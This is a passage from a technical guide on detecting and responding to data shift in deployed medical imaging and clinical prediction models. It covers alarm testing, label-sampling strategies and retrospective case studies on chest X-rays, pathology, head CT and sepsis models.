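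Mean absolute error does measure the level, but it depends heavily on how many shifts are mild. If the error stays the same in nine of ten windows and rises by 0.10 in the other, an estimator that always reports "no change" misses the rise, yet its mean absolute error is only 0.01. The detection rate most directly measures what the operator wants to know, provided the false alarm rate is reported with it. However, it counts a rise of 0.051 the same as one of 0.30, and it changes with the tolerance.

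Published tests often report only some of these. Deng, Tu and colleagues compared signals by rank correlation with accuracy and by the straight-line fits described earlier, but neither measure tests an alarm. The paper on feature attributions puts the signal and model performance on a common scale before measuring the gap between them, so Estimator A would get a perfect score. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports estimation error and the detection of harmful shifts separately, which is more useful to an operator.

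### Two chest X-ray models and 30 image conditions

Badea and colleagues built a test to find out what different alarms respond to. They applied two public networks to chest X-rays from ChestMNIST. Both networks had the same design (DenseNet-121), but one was trained on X-rays from the CheXpert collection and the other on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The outcomes were five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

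The experiment used 4,000 images to calibrate the probabilities and set the decision thresholds, another 2,000 as reference data and 2,000 more for monitoring. The monitoring images were then altered in ten ways, including brightness, blur, rotation and a blocked-out centre, at three strengths each. The main protocol was written before any results on the altered images were computed.

The monitors used data from different stages of the same computation: the pixels, the representation (the 1,024 features that enter the last layer), the logits (the five raw scores) and the probabilities. Badea and colleagues first compressed the representation to the 64 combinations of features that varied most in the reference data.

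The alarm compared 200 reference images with 200 monitoring images using MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), which passes each image through a set of nonlinear functions and compares the two groups' averages. The 400 images were then shuffled between the groups 999 times. The alarm sounded if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the original grouping did.

### Changing the representation but no output

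The last layer of each network computes

z = Wh + b

where h is the list of 1,024 features, W holds one row of weights for each output and b is a list of constants. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the features. If we add a change δ to the features, the outputs change by Wδ, so any δ with Wδ = 0 leaves them all exactly as they were.

Suppose a network has two features and one output, which is their sum. Adding 1 to the first feature and subtracting 1 from the second changes the features but not the output. With 1,024 features and 18 outputs, a change δ must satisfy at most 18 conditions to leave every output the same, so the features can change in at least 1,006 independent directions without affecting the outputs. These networks had 1,013 such directions because seven of the outputs had weights of practically zero.

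To find one, Badea and colleagues started with the direction v in which the reference features vary most and removed the part that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

Here Wv is the change that v would cause in the outputs. Multiplying it by Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺ gives the smallest change in the features that would have the same effect. Subtracting that change from v leaves v_null, which has no effect on the outputs. In the two-feature network, W = (1, 1). If v = (3, 1), then Wv = 4, the smallest change with the same effect is (2, 2), and v_null is (1, −1).

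They added this direction to every image's features at three strengths in each network. These six interventions, which also appear in the first chapter, all set off the representation monitor. None set off the logit monitor, and the Brier score changed by less than one part in a billion. The interventions' MMD values were within the range that the 30 image conditions produced, so the interventions were not unreasonably large.

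The representation monitor can miss changes too. It never raised an alarm when Badea and colleagues moved the features only in directions outside the 64 combinations it kept. It also isn't always more sensitive than the logit monitor. In a follow-up with two newer networks, they changed the features just enough to add a constant to every logit. The representation monitor missed all six of these changes, while the logit monitor detected the four larger ones, which also worsened the Brier score.

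### Which signals predicted harm

Across the 30 image conditions and both original networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in 3% to 7% of windows, about the 5% false-alarm rate expected of the test.

Many of the conditions behind the 97% did little damage, so the figure does not necessarily show success. In the follow-up, the representation monitor flagged 57 of 60 cases. In at least half of the 60, the Brier score worsened by no more than 0.0006, so at least 27 of the 57 alarms would be false for an operator who tolerates a worsening of 0.001. The geometry partly explains this. In the original networks, under a typical image condition, about 87% of the squared change in the features was in directions that do not affect the five outputs.

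Badea and colleagues then tested whether each signal could predict how much an alteration harmed performance. They fitted a line from the signal to the change in Brier score, using nine families of alteration and one network, and used it to predict the change for the tenth family in the other network. The table gives the mean absolute error of these predictions, divided by the error from always predicting the average change in the nine training families. A value above 1 means that predictions from the signal were less accurate than that average. "Mean" signals measure how far the average has moved.

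| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities, mean | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Logits, mean | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Logits, MMD | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Pixels, mean | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Representation, mean | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Representation, MMD | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Share of cases with high predicted error | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

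For the Brier score, the mean probability was clearly the best signal. Its predictions were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for the baseline. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the top three signals in the table, which include neither representation signal, beat both this baseline and one based on the strength of the alteration.

When harm meant a loss of AUROC or F1, the order of the signals nearly reversed, with the representation's MMD becoming the best and the mean probability the worst. One reason is that an alteration that raises every patient's score by the same amount changes the mean probability and can worsen the Brier score, but leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. The AUROC and F1 comparisons were not planned in advance and have no significance tests, so the exact order matters less than the size of the reversal.

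The mean probability is also a real example of Estimator A's problem. Its rank correlation with harm was at least 0.52 for every performance measure the study used, but it predicted the size of the loss in AUROC and F1 less accurately than the baseline did.

An alarm that passes a test for one performance measure needs a new test for another, because the same shift can worsen one and improve the other. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 cases, so an operator who cared only about calibration would count those shifts as improvements. Outside medicine, Darabi and colleagues used estimated squared error to choose between methods for reading a radio channel, and 33–39% of data blocks then failed, compared with 16–17% when a standard method was used throughout. The estimates Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues made without labels were off by an average of 8.1 points for AUROC, far more than for accuracy.

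### How far the result carries

The result from the intervention that preserves every output follows from algebra, so it doesn't depend on how good the networks are. The ranking of signals is less certain. All 30 conditions were artificial, and none involved a new hospital, a different mix of patients or a change in prevalence. Simple alterations imitated a change of scanner poorly in the tests by Stammel and colleagues, so the ranking could easily differ on real shifts. A later chapter covers Kore and colleagues' study of a real series of hospital X-rays.

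Both original networks also fell short of the study's own minimum, an average AUROC of 0.75 on the new images. They reached 0.733 and 0.714, but Badea and colleagues kept them and disclosed the decision. The two newer networks met the minimum, with 0.765 and 0.772. The output-preserving intervention gave the same result on them, and the mean probability again predicted Brier harm best. However, the representation signals also beat the baseline on the newer networks, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, so their failure in the main test may be specific to the original networks.

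The last row of the table is not a fair test of the selector that Amoukou and colleagues proposed. The model that predicted errors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error for the two networks, less than in Amoukou and colleagues' tests, and Badea and colleagues left out the sequential part of the method. They also tested fixed batches, so their study provides no evidence about detection delay.

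### Acceptance criteria

A hospital can turn all this into a page of criteria and sign it before the test begins. The limits below are examples for the X-ray classifier. Twenty shifts of each kind give only a rough estimate. If the alarm catches 18 of 20 harmful shifts, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 68% to 99%, and it is wider if several shifts belong to one family.

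| Criterion | Example limit |
| --- | --- |
| Definition of harm | Error up by more than 0.05, or recall down by more than 0.10, in a week of 1,000 films |
| Test shifts | At least 20 harmful and 20 harmless, from at least eight families, with real changes of scanner or site among them |
| Unchanged data | At most one alarm in 50 weeks |
| Harmless shifts | Alarms on at most 2 of 20 |
| Harmful shifts | Alarms on at least 18 of 20, with no family missed entirely |
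| Delay | Less than half the usual wait for labels |
| Simple alternative | Catches more harmful shifts than an alarm on mean confidence with the same false alarm rate |
| Output-preserving change | No more alarms than on unchanged data |
| Known misses | A written list, starting with concept shifts that leave the films unchanged |

If the alarm fails, the hospital can adjust the threshold or choose another signal. It then needs to test the alarm on new data shifts, because the old ones influenced the design.

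## Acting on an alarm and checking its silence

Even an alarm that meets every criterion in the last chapter only gives the hospital a reason to investigate. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, point out that most monitoring stops at the alarm and leaves operators to decide whether to recalibrate, collect labels, retrain or go back to an older version. Starting with the quickest checks makes sense because a few of them can settle the matter within an hour.

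### Ruling out a fault

A fault in the data can produce unfamiliar inputs, low confidence and wrong predictions together. The hospital should open a few dozen of the week's films and look for inverted contrast, cropping, duplicates or the wrong body part. It should also run the stored reference films through the current system. If their mean confidence is no longer 0.94, the software has changed. If it is still 0.94, the cause is in the new films or in how they are processed before they reach the classifier.

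The next step is to check which films changed. Suppose mean confidence in the reference data was 0.95 on films from the fixed scanner and 0.85 on films from the portable one, which supplied 10% of them. If the portable scanner's share rises to 70%, overall mean confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.88, although the mean for each scanner is unchanged. If confidence instead drops by 0.06 on both scanners overnight, a change in image processing is more likely. The hospital can repeat the comparison by ward, age group and predicted class, but if it tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level, about one will look unusual by chance.

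### Reading the signals together

In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, Roschewitz and colleagues found that comparing the classifier's outputs worked best for detecting prevalence shifts, while comparing image features worked best for covariate shifts. The output test detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. Feature tests detected less than half of the prevalence shifts on average.

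They combined the two to identify the type of shift:

1. Test both the outputs and the features for a change. The features come from a separate network trained without labels, which retains details that the classifier ignores.
2. If either has changed, estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the reference data to match that prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, call it a prevalence shift. If it remains, there is a covariate shift.
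5. In that case, compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, call it a mixture of both.

With 1,000 images, this method identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500, it identified 89% of changes of scanner or image source. It has no category for concept shift, so it would report no shift after a guideline revision that left the films unchanged.

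The table extends this reasoning to other signals.

| Signals | What they suggest | What they cannot settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar inputs, stable confidence | A new scanner or patient group | Whether the classifier copes with it or makes confident errors |
| Familiar inputs, falling confidence | More borderline cases, or software that rescales the scores | Whether any more predictions are wrong |
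| Unfamiliar inputs, falling confidence | A change that affects what the classifier relies on | How far error has risen |
| More predictions of pneumonia, familiar inputs | A prevalence shift | Whether the extra predictions are right |
| More disagreement in an ensemble, stable confidence in the deployed model | Films that the training data do not settle | Whether the deployed model or the other models are wrong |
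| Unfamiliar inputs, rising confidence | Easier cases, or a shortcut that has become more prominent | Which of the two it is |
| No change in any signal | No visible change in inputs or outputs | Whether the correct labels have changed |

Similar shifts in a model's inputs can accompany either a fall or a rise in its error. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026), a model trained to predict income from Californian census data had an error of 17.1% in California. Average inputs in the District of Columbia and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but error fell to 14.9% in the District of Columbia and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses a change in the inputs only as a reason to collect labels, and bases the alarm on the labels alone.

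### How many labels to collect

The hospital draws films at random from the period after the alarm, and a radiologist reads them without seeing the classifier's answers. If a share a of n predictions is right, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 200 films and an accuracy of 0.80, this is 0.055.

| Films labelled | 95% interval if 80% are right | Rules out 0.90 (no change) | Rules out 0.85 (the tolerance) |
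| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.69–0.91 | No | No |
| 100 | 0.72–0.88 | Yes | No |
| 200 | 0.745–0.855 | Yes | No, narrowly |
| 400 | 0.76–0.84 | Yes | Yes |

So 200 labels are enough to show that accuracy has fallen from 0.90, but not quite enough to show that it has fallen by more than the hospital accepts. I would still act on that result while collecting the other 200 labels, because most of the interval is outside the hospital's tolerance.

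Estimating recall for a rare class takes far more labelled examples. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 200 X-rays will include about ten pneumonia cases. If the classifier finds eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 44% to 97%.

### Labelling the doubtful films

Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the regions of highest uncertainty first, because models often do badly there. This finds errors quickly, but it doesn't measure the overall error rate. Suppose that in the later week 120 of the 200 least confident predictions are wrong, along with 80 of the other 800. A hospital that labelled only the first group would estimate the error rate at 0.60 instead of 0.20 and miss the other 80 errors.

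Weighting corrects this if every film has some chance of selection. If film i has a probability π_i of being labelled, and z_i is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the estimate for N films is

estimated error = (1/N) × Σ z_i / π_i, summed over the labelled films

Suppose the radiologist reads 100 films from each group. Each doubtful film had a one in two chance of selection, so it counts as two films, and each confident film counts as eight. If 60 of the doubtful predictions and 10 of the confident ones are wrong, the estimated error rate is (60 × 2 + 10 × 8)/1,000 = 0.20. Without the weights, it would be 70/200 = 0.35. Weighting cannot correct the estimate if the sample excludes confident films altogether.

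Oversampling doubtful films doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Here the margin is 0.051 with 100 films from each group and 0.048 with 40 doubtful and 160 confident films, which matches their shares of the week. Simple random sampling gives 0.055. Checking many confident films helps because each error among them has a large weight in the estimate.

The gains are larger when errors are rare and the scores find most of them. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides cases into groups, samples likely errors more often within each group, then reweights the results to correct for this. For a digit classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the mean squared error of 100 random labels. For a credit model with a 19% error rate, 500 labels gave about 70% of the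 mean squared error of 500 random labels. Grouping partly protects against bad scores. On a small breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without groups was slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was better. On another set of digits, however, the version without groups was clearly better.

### Choosing a response

If 20 of 200 random predictions are wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate is 0.06 to 0.14. The whole interval is below the limit of 0.15, so the hospital can keep using the classifier and treat the alarm as false. If the errors are mostly on portable films, the hospital can restrict the classifier to the fixed scanner while it investigates.

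Recalibration suits a prevalence shift in which the classifier still ranks patients well. But correcting the probabilities doesn't by itself change which patients the classifier predicts have pneumonia. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that decision rules tuned at the old prevalence may not suit the new one, so the hospital also has to review the cut-off.

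Going back to an older version helps if an update caused the trouble, but not if the patients have changed. Retraining takes longest and needs labels from the new conditions. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) separates labels chosen to improve a model from labels chosen to test it, and notes that both take the same experts' time. A hospital that uses all its labels for retraining has none left to test whether the new model is better. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) addresses this problem with a shared label budget. If the error is well past the tolerance, the safe option is to stop the classifier and return to human reading until a remedy has passed such a test.

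Lamaakal and colleagues automate part of this choice and require evidence that the model is still accurate enough, rather than evidence that it has failed. Their system makes predictions normally only while an upper bound on recent error, computed from labels for randomly chosen cases, stays below a limit. Otherwise it hands cases to people and schedules retraining or a return to an older version. With a simple interval and a limit of 0.15, the X-ray classifier could continue after 20 errors in 200 films but not after 5 errors in 50. The observed error rate is 0.10 in both cases, but the interval for the smaller sample extends to 0.18.

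On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, the system had no safety violations, compared with 46 for an alarm that led to no action. An alarm without action was sure to do badly, so a fairer comparison is the same system without the upper bound. That version had 7 violations and took 98 time steps to recover, compared with 62 for the full system. Adding the bound raised the total cost from 18.7 to 24.6, in units where one label costs 0.05 and retraining costs 12. A hospital's real costs could be quite different.

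### Routine labels when nothing sounds

When no alarm sounds, the classifier may be working well, it may be making confident errors, or the correct labels may have changed. Unlabelled data isn't always enough to distinguish these possibilities (see the two-worlds argument), so the hospital needs labels for a random sample of cases even when every signal is steady.

Suppose a radiologist reads 50 random films a week, or 5% of the total. Every four weeks, the hospital counts the model's wrong predictions on those 200 films. It expects 20 if the error rate is still 0.10 and 40 if the rate has doubled. If it counts more than 30, it labels another 400 films.

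At an error of 0.10, the count exceeds 30 about 1% of the time, which gives roughly a 12% chance of an unnecessary follow-up in a year. At an error of 0.20, it exceeds 30 about 95% of the time, so the check would very probably detect a sudden doubling by the end of the first full four-week block, at most eight weeks after the change. With ten films a week, the same rule would need up to 40 weeks. The readers also need to apply current guidelines, or the sample will miss the kind of concept shift it is meant to detect.

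Unlabelled signals can speed up detection by indicating when to label more cases. Suppose a monitor labels one case in 100 and labels more only after finding errors. If a change comes just after a label, the monitor gets no information about it from the next 99 cases. Cao proved that no rule based only on past labels can avoid this kind of delay, whereas a rule that also uses the inputs can start labelling at once if they change.

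In Cao's income task, with labels for about 1% of cases in normal conditions, the input-triggered rule took an average of 1,063 to 2,030 cases to detect harmful shifts between states. The best of three label-only rules took about three and a half times as long, while a hybrid of the two approaches was as fast as the input-triggered rule. The ranking reversed when Cao changed the correct answers and left the inputs alone. In 153 of 500 runs, the input-triggered rule had still not detected the change after 200,000 cases. A label-only rule took 4,906 cases on average, and the hybrid took 9,614 because it had to split its budget.

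The drawback is that harmless shifts also prompt requests for labels. In the District of Columbia, the input trigger requested more than 99% of all labels even though error had fallen. A hospital that bought a new scanner would need to cap the extra readings, or reset the trigger once a random sample had shown that the classifier was still accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

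Unlabelled cases can also make a small random sample more precise. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDemon*, combined unlabelled data with a few labels requested on demand. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the combined method of Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, adds a guarantee on false alarms. It works in rounds:

1. Obtain true labels for a few current cases and leave the rest unlabelled.
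2. Have a second model label all of them.
3. Measure the deployed model's apparent error against the second model's labels, separately for the two groups.
4. Use the truly labelled cases to correct the apparent error.
5. Average the estimates over all rounds, then apply the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

The estimate for one round is

η × apparent error on unlabelled cases + true error on labelled cases − η × apparent error on labelled cases

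where η sets how much weight the second model gets. Suppose the X-ray classifier is wrong on 40 of 200 labelled films. The second model disagrees with it on 30 of these (0.15) and on 128 of 800 unlabelled films (0.16). With η = 0.5, the estimate is 0.08 + 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.205. The second model's mistakes cancel out on average because both groups come from the same population.

The benefit depends on how well the second model detects errors. If it disagrees with 60% of the classifier's wrong predictions and 5% of its right ones, the best η is about 0.52, and the 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 280 labels used alone. With η = 1, they match only about 210. Zhang and colleagues choose η from earlier rounds, so that the current data can't bias it.

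The guarantee holds for any type of shift and any second model, however poor, unlike the guarantees of the fully label-free sequential tests. But it requires true labels in every round, from cases that represent the current stream. If error is measured as the share of wrong predictions, the deployed model can't serve as its own second model, because it never disagrees with itself. Zhang and colleagues used the squared error of the probabilities when the deployed model filled both roles.

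With one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per round, the combined method raised the alarm slightly earlier than the labels-only method. On the increasingly noisy photographs, its alarm came about 160 rounds after the error passed the limit, compared with about 200 for labels only. In a test where a small language model began to receive harder questions, the error passed the limit at round 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about round 500, and the labels-only method at about round 530. The alarm came earlier with a stronger second model, on average at round 450 with GPT-4.1 and round 509 with a model with three billion parameters.

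### Following a gradual change

Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, use labels more sparingly, but they have to assume that the data change slowly. Their method carries old labels forward:

1. Start with labelled reference cases.
2. At each time step, match the new cases to those of the step before, choosing the matches that minimise the total distance (a technique called optimal transport).
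3. Follow the chain of matches back to the labelled cases, which gives each new case a probability for every label.
4. Compare these probabilities with the model's predictions to estimate its accuracy.
5. If the estimate is too uncertain, obtain true labels for the most uncertain cases and use them from then on.

Suppose a new film's matches put 70% of their weight on pneumonia and 30% on no pneumonia. If the classifier predicts no pneumonia, the film counts as 0.7 of an error. It is also a strong candidate for labelling because its matches conflict.

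The method assumes that similar cases in consecutive steps have similar labels. Koebler and colleagues proved that, if this holds, the estimation error stays within a limit that grows with the number of steps. When the steps are small, the method can follow some changes for which direct comparison with the reference data fails. In one test, two interlocking crescents of points slowly rotated through 200 degrees, so that each class moved into places the other had occupied. The average error in estimated accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 23 to 25 for direct comparison and at least 32 for confidence-based methods. It fell to about 2.5 points when the method requested labels for half the cases in 10 of the 100 steps, or about 5% of all cases.

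Without new labels, the estimates were off by about 29 points on a simpler pair of clusters, so the matching can fail badly even when the change is gradual. On photographs with seven kinds of gradual alteration, the average error was 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 for ATC, but other methods did better on two of the seven kinds.

The most realistic test used American yearbook portraits. A model learned to classify gender from portraits of 1930 to 1934, and Koebler and colleagues monitored it on later portraits, up to 2013. Its accuracy held steady until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. They link the drop to men's hairstyles around 1980, which resembled women's around 1930. Only their method detected the drop without labels, and it needed new labels to follow the recovery.

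Labelling the most uncertain cases doesn't bias this estimate in the way described earlier, because the other cases keep their inferred labels. But nobody checks those inferred labels. If radiologists stopped calling faint shadows pneumonia overnight, the method would still match each new film to similar older films with the old label. Because the matches would agree, the uncertainty would stay low and the method would select no films for labelling. The 50 random films a week would still reveal the change.

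## Alarms for medical imaging and clinical prediction models

Most of the evidence about alarms for medical models is retrospective, from replays of stored cases whose labels researchers already have. This includes Flühmann and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, the tests of MOVAL on skin lesions and D3M on hospital records, and Badea and colleagues' comparison of signals. Replays can show whether a signal would have followed a rise in error, but not how well a monitor would work when labels arrive late or when staff react to the model in ways that change the data.

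### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*CheXstray* (2022) was an early attempt to monitor a chest X-ray model without labels. It combined patient demographics, scanner metadata, image features and the model's predicted probabilities into one drift score. In a retrospective test, this score correlated with performance measured with labels. But a score can correlate with performance and still not be a useful alarm, as in the example of Estimators A and B in the chapter on testing.

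*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) replayed 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Ontario took between 2016 and 2020. The pandemic caused a large shift in the data from March 2020, as a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage became frequent and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

The study tested three label-free signals. The first was based on the images and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each film into 512 numbers. The second used the classifier's probabilities for 14 findings, and the third combined the two. For each signal, the study used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to test whether 500 films from one 30-day period differed from 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

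The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic. The combined signal detected the start and end of the wave, with a delay. The main result covers only the combined signal, so it doesn't show whether the images or the outputs were responsible for the detection.

If error didn't rise, these were false alarms, but the evidence that performance held up is incomplete. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which could have worsened undetected. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well for nine years while their predicted risks became less accurate.

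The signal would also fade after a lasting change, because the reference films were recent. After about three months, both samples would come from the new conditions and the test would find no difference between them.

Kore and colleagues then simulated changes in the patient population, this time with 4,000 films per sample. AUROC again stayed fairly stable in most cases. The output-based signal was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, which usually did better than the signal from images alone. Sensitivity varied a lot between patient groups, and the researchers could not explain why. The combined signal detected the change when patients aged 18–35 replaced 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 it took 30%.

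The test was much less sensitive with small samples. With 4,000 films, it detected extra male patients once they replaced 40% of the sample. If half the patients were men before, that would raise their share to 70%. With 500 films, it missed the change even when extra male patients replaced 50% of the sample. A hospital that takes 1,000 films a week would need four weeks to collect 4,000.

Kore and colleagues see these alarms mainly as a prompt to measure performance again, which they say can help even a hospital with labels. Suppose a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its patient population, and finds 7 errors among the men and 2 among the women, an error rate of 9%. If women later make up 90% of patients and the audit sample stays the same, the audit will still give 9%, but the true rate will be about 19%. With an alarm for the change in patients, the hospital would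 know to change its sample.

### Two new pathology sites

A more recent retrospective study gives a clearer example of a large data shift that did not harm model performance. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, which classifies a patch of tissue by comparing it with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The images came from Camelyon17. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied the reference data, and two others with different scanners served as new sites.

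Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new site, half of them showing tumour. They divided each batch's shift score by the typical score of batches from the reference hospitals. Their confidence indicator was

2 × the average of |p − 0.5|

where p is the predicted probability of tumour. With two classes, this equals twice the mean confidence minus 1, so mean confidence changes by half as much as the indicator.

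| | Site with Hamamatsu scanner | Site with Philips scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD, compared with reference batches | About 25 times | About 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with reference batches | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC (AUROC) | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence indicator | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in mean confidence | −0.025 to −0.03 | +0.045 to +0.06 |

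Every measure of shift flagged both sites, so an alarm based on any of them would have been right about the Hamamatsu site but wrong about the Philips site, where the model did slightly better. Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large at the Philips site as at the Hamamatsu site. The confidence indicator moved in the right direction at both.

However, mean confidence fell by at most 3 points at the site where AUC fell by about 25. A 3-point fall is detectable with 5,000 patches, since the standard error of their mean confidence is at most 0.35 points if the patches are independent. But an operator who used the fall in confidence to estimate the loss of accuracy would probably have thought the problem minor.

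The study also has only two new sites. The 20 batches from each site are samples of the same images, so the 40 batches amount to two observations. Guan and Zhou used labels to keep tumour images at 50% of every batch, which a hospital couldn't do during deployment.

### A second opinion on brain scans

Hospitals often can't see a commercial program's confidence scores. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, a 2025 preprint from Stanford, describes a monitor that needs only the program's final answer. Five networks of different designs independently analyze each head CT scan, and the monitor counts how many give the same answer as the program. The researchers tested it retrospectively with an FDA-cleared program on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed bleeding.

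| Program's answer | All five networks agree (wrong) | At least one disagrees (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeding | 653 (21) | 190 (39) |
| No bleeding | 964 (117) | 1,112 (415) |
| Total | 1,617 (138) | 1,302 (454) |

The program was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and on about 35% of the rest, so disagreement helps identify scans that need a closer look. But all five networks agreed with the program on 138 of its 592 errors (23%), and 117 of these were bleeds that they all missed. The 138 errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding.

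Agreement on "no bleeding" is more reassuring where bleeding is rare. In this sample, 12% of the undisputed "no bleeding" answers were wrong. If only 5% of scans showed bleeding and they were just as hard to read, 0.9% of those answers would be wrong.

Prevalence also affects whether the flags are worth the radiologists' time. The monitor flags a "bleeding" answer if at most two networks agree with it, and a "no bleeding" answer if none do. In this case-by-case use, a false alarm is a flagged scan that the program read correctly. The researchers assume that radiologists correct every error among the flagged scans. The table compares the relative gain in accuracy with the false alarm rate.

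| Scans with bleeding | "Bleeding": gain | "Bleeding": false alarms | "No bleeding": gain | "No bleeding": false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

For "bleeding" answers, the gains are much larger than the false alarm rates at every prevalence. For "no bleeding" answers, the two are about equal at 15% prevalence. At 5%, radiologists would correct about 4 errors in every 1,000 such answers and review about 14 scans unnecessarily. A hospital might well accept those extra reviews for a condition as dangerous as a brain bleed. At Stanford in 2024, bleeding appeared on 35% of inpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans, so the bottom row is closest to emergency care.

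The researchers also propose tracking agreement over days or weeks to detect a fall in the program's performance, but they did not test this. Their counts suggest that it could miss a change in the prevalence of bleeding. At least one network disagreed with the program on 43% of scans with bleeding and 46% of scans without, while the program's error rates on the two groups were 40% and 4%.

Suppose the share of scans with bleeding rises from 5% to 30%, and scans of each kind stay as difficult as before. The program's error rate rises from 5.6% to 14.8%, but the share of disputed scans barely changes, from 45.7% to 45.0%. The share of "bleeding" answers rises from 6.5% to 20%, so counting these answers would give a better alarm for this shift.

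### A simulated monitor at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on stored films at two NHS trusts to simulate live monitoring. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The study had no true labels, so it can't show whether any alarm coincided with a rise in error.

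At the first site, the input monitor flagged 78 of 898 films as unusual, most of them because of real problems such as poor positioning. But the team set the threshold using the same films, slightly above the 90th percentile of their scores, so this method would flag a little under a tenth of any batch. The flags can help staff find bad films, but they can't detect a shift from the number of flags unless the threshold comes from separate reference data.

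For each finding, the output monitor compared the number of positive answers the program gave with the number expected for patients of that age and sex. It used one CUSUM chart to look for a doubling of the odds of a positive answer and another for a halving. Across the two programs, four findings set off an alarm. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for running many charts. With 40 findings and two charts for each, chance alone would produce about four alarms.

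Luis and colleagues also asked readers to accept or reject the programs' answers over ten sessions. At one site, the acceptance rate stayed level. At the other, it rose from about 70% to just over 80% according to the fitted model, although the programs had not changed. The readers may have learned when to trust the programs or started to rely on them too much. A hospital that used the acceptance rate to track accuracy would have concluded that the programs were improving.

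The study's input and output results cover only the first site, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the team tried to extract the second site's data after that.

### A sepsis model that can withhold its prediction

A patient's record can look unfamiliar because the patient is unusual or only because nobody ordered a blood test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) proposes practical tests for choosing an out-of-distribution detector for a particular medical dataset and illustrates them on health records. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) benchmarks such detectors on medical tables. Both studies are retrospective, and a hospital that adopts a detector still has to decide what to do with flagged records.

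COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour, withholds its prediction for such records. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe the method:

1. Compress the patient's measurements into a short list of features, giving less weight to older measurements.
2. Compare these features with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without.
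3. For each set, compute a conformal p-value from how closely the new features match the stored examples.
4. Make a prediction if either p-value is above 0.05. Otherwise, mark the case "indeterminate".

COMPOSER's developers selected examples partly for having few missing values and accurate predictions, so we can't assume that about 5% of ordinary cases will fall below the limit for their own set, as we could with randomly chosen examples. In retrospective tests at two hospital systems, COMPOSER withheld 14–28% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 6.5–14% in the hours around the onset of sepsis.

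The filter withheld every relevant prediction for a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis. At the second hospital system, COMPOSER gave 78–86% fewer false alerts than a plain neural network, though the two networks differed in other ways besides the filter.

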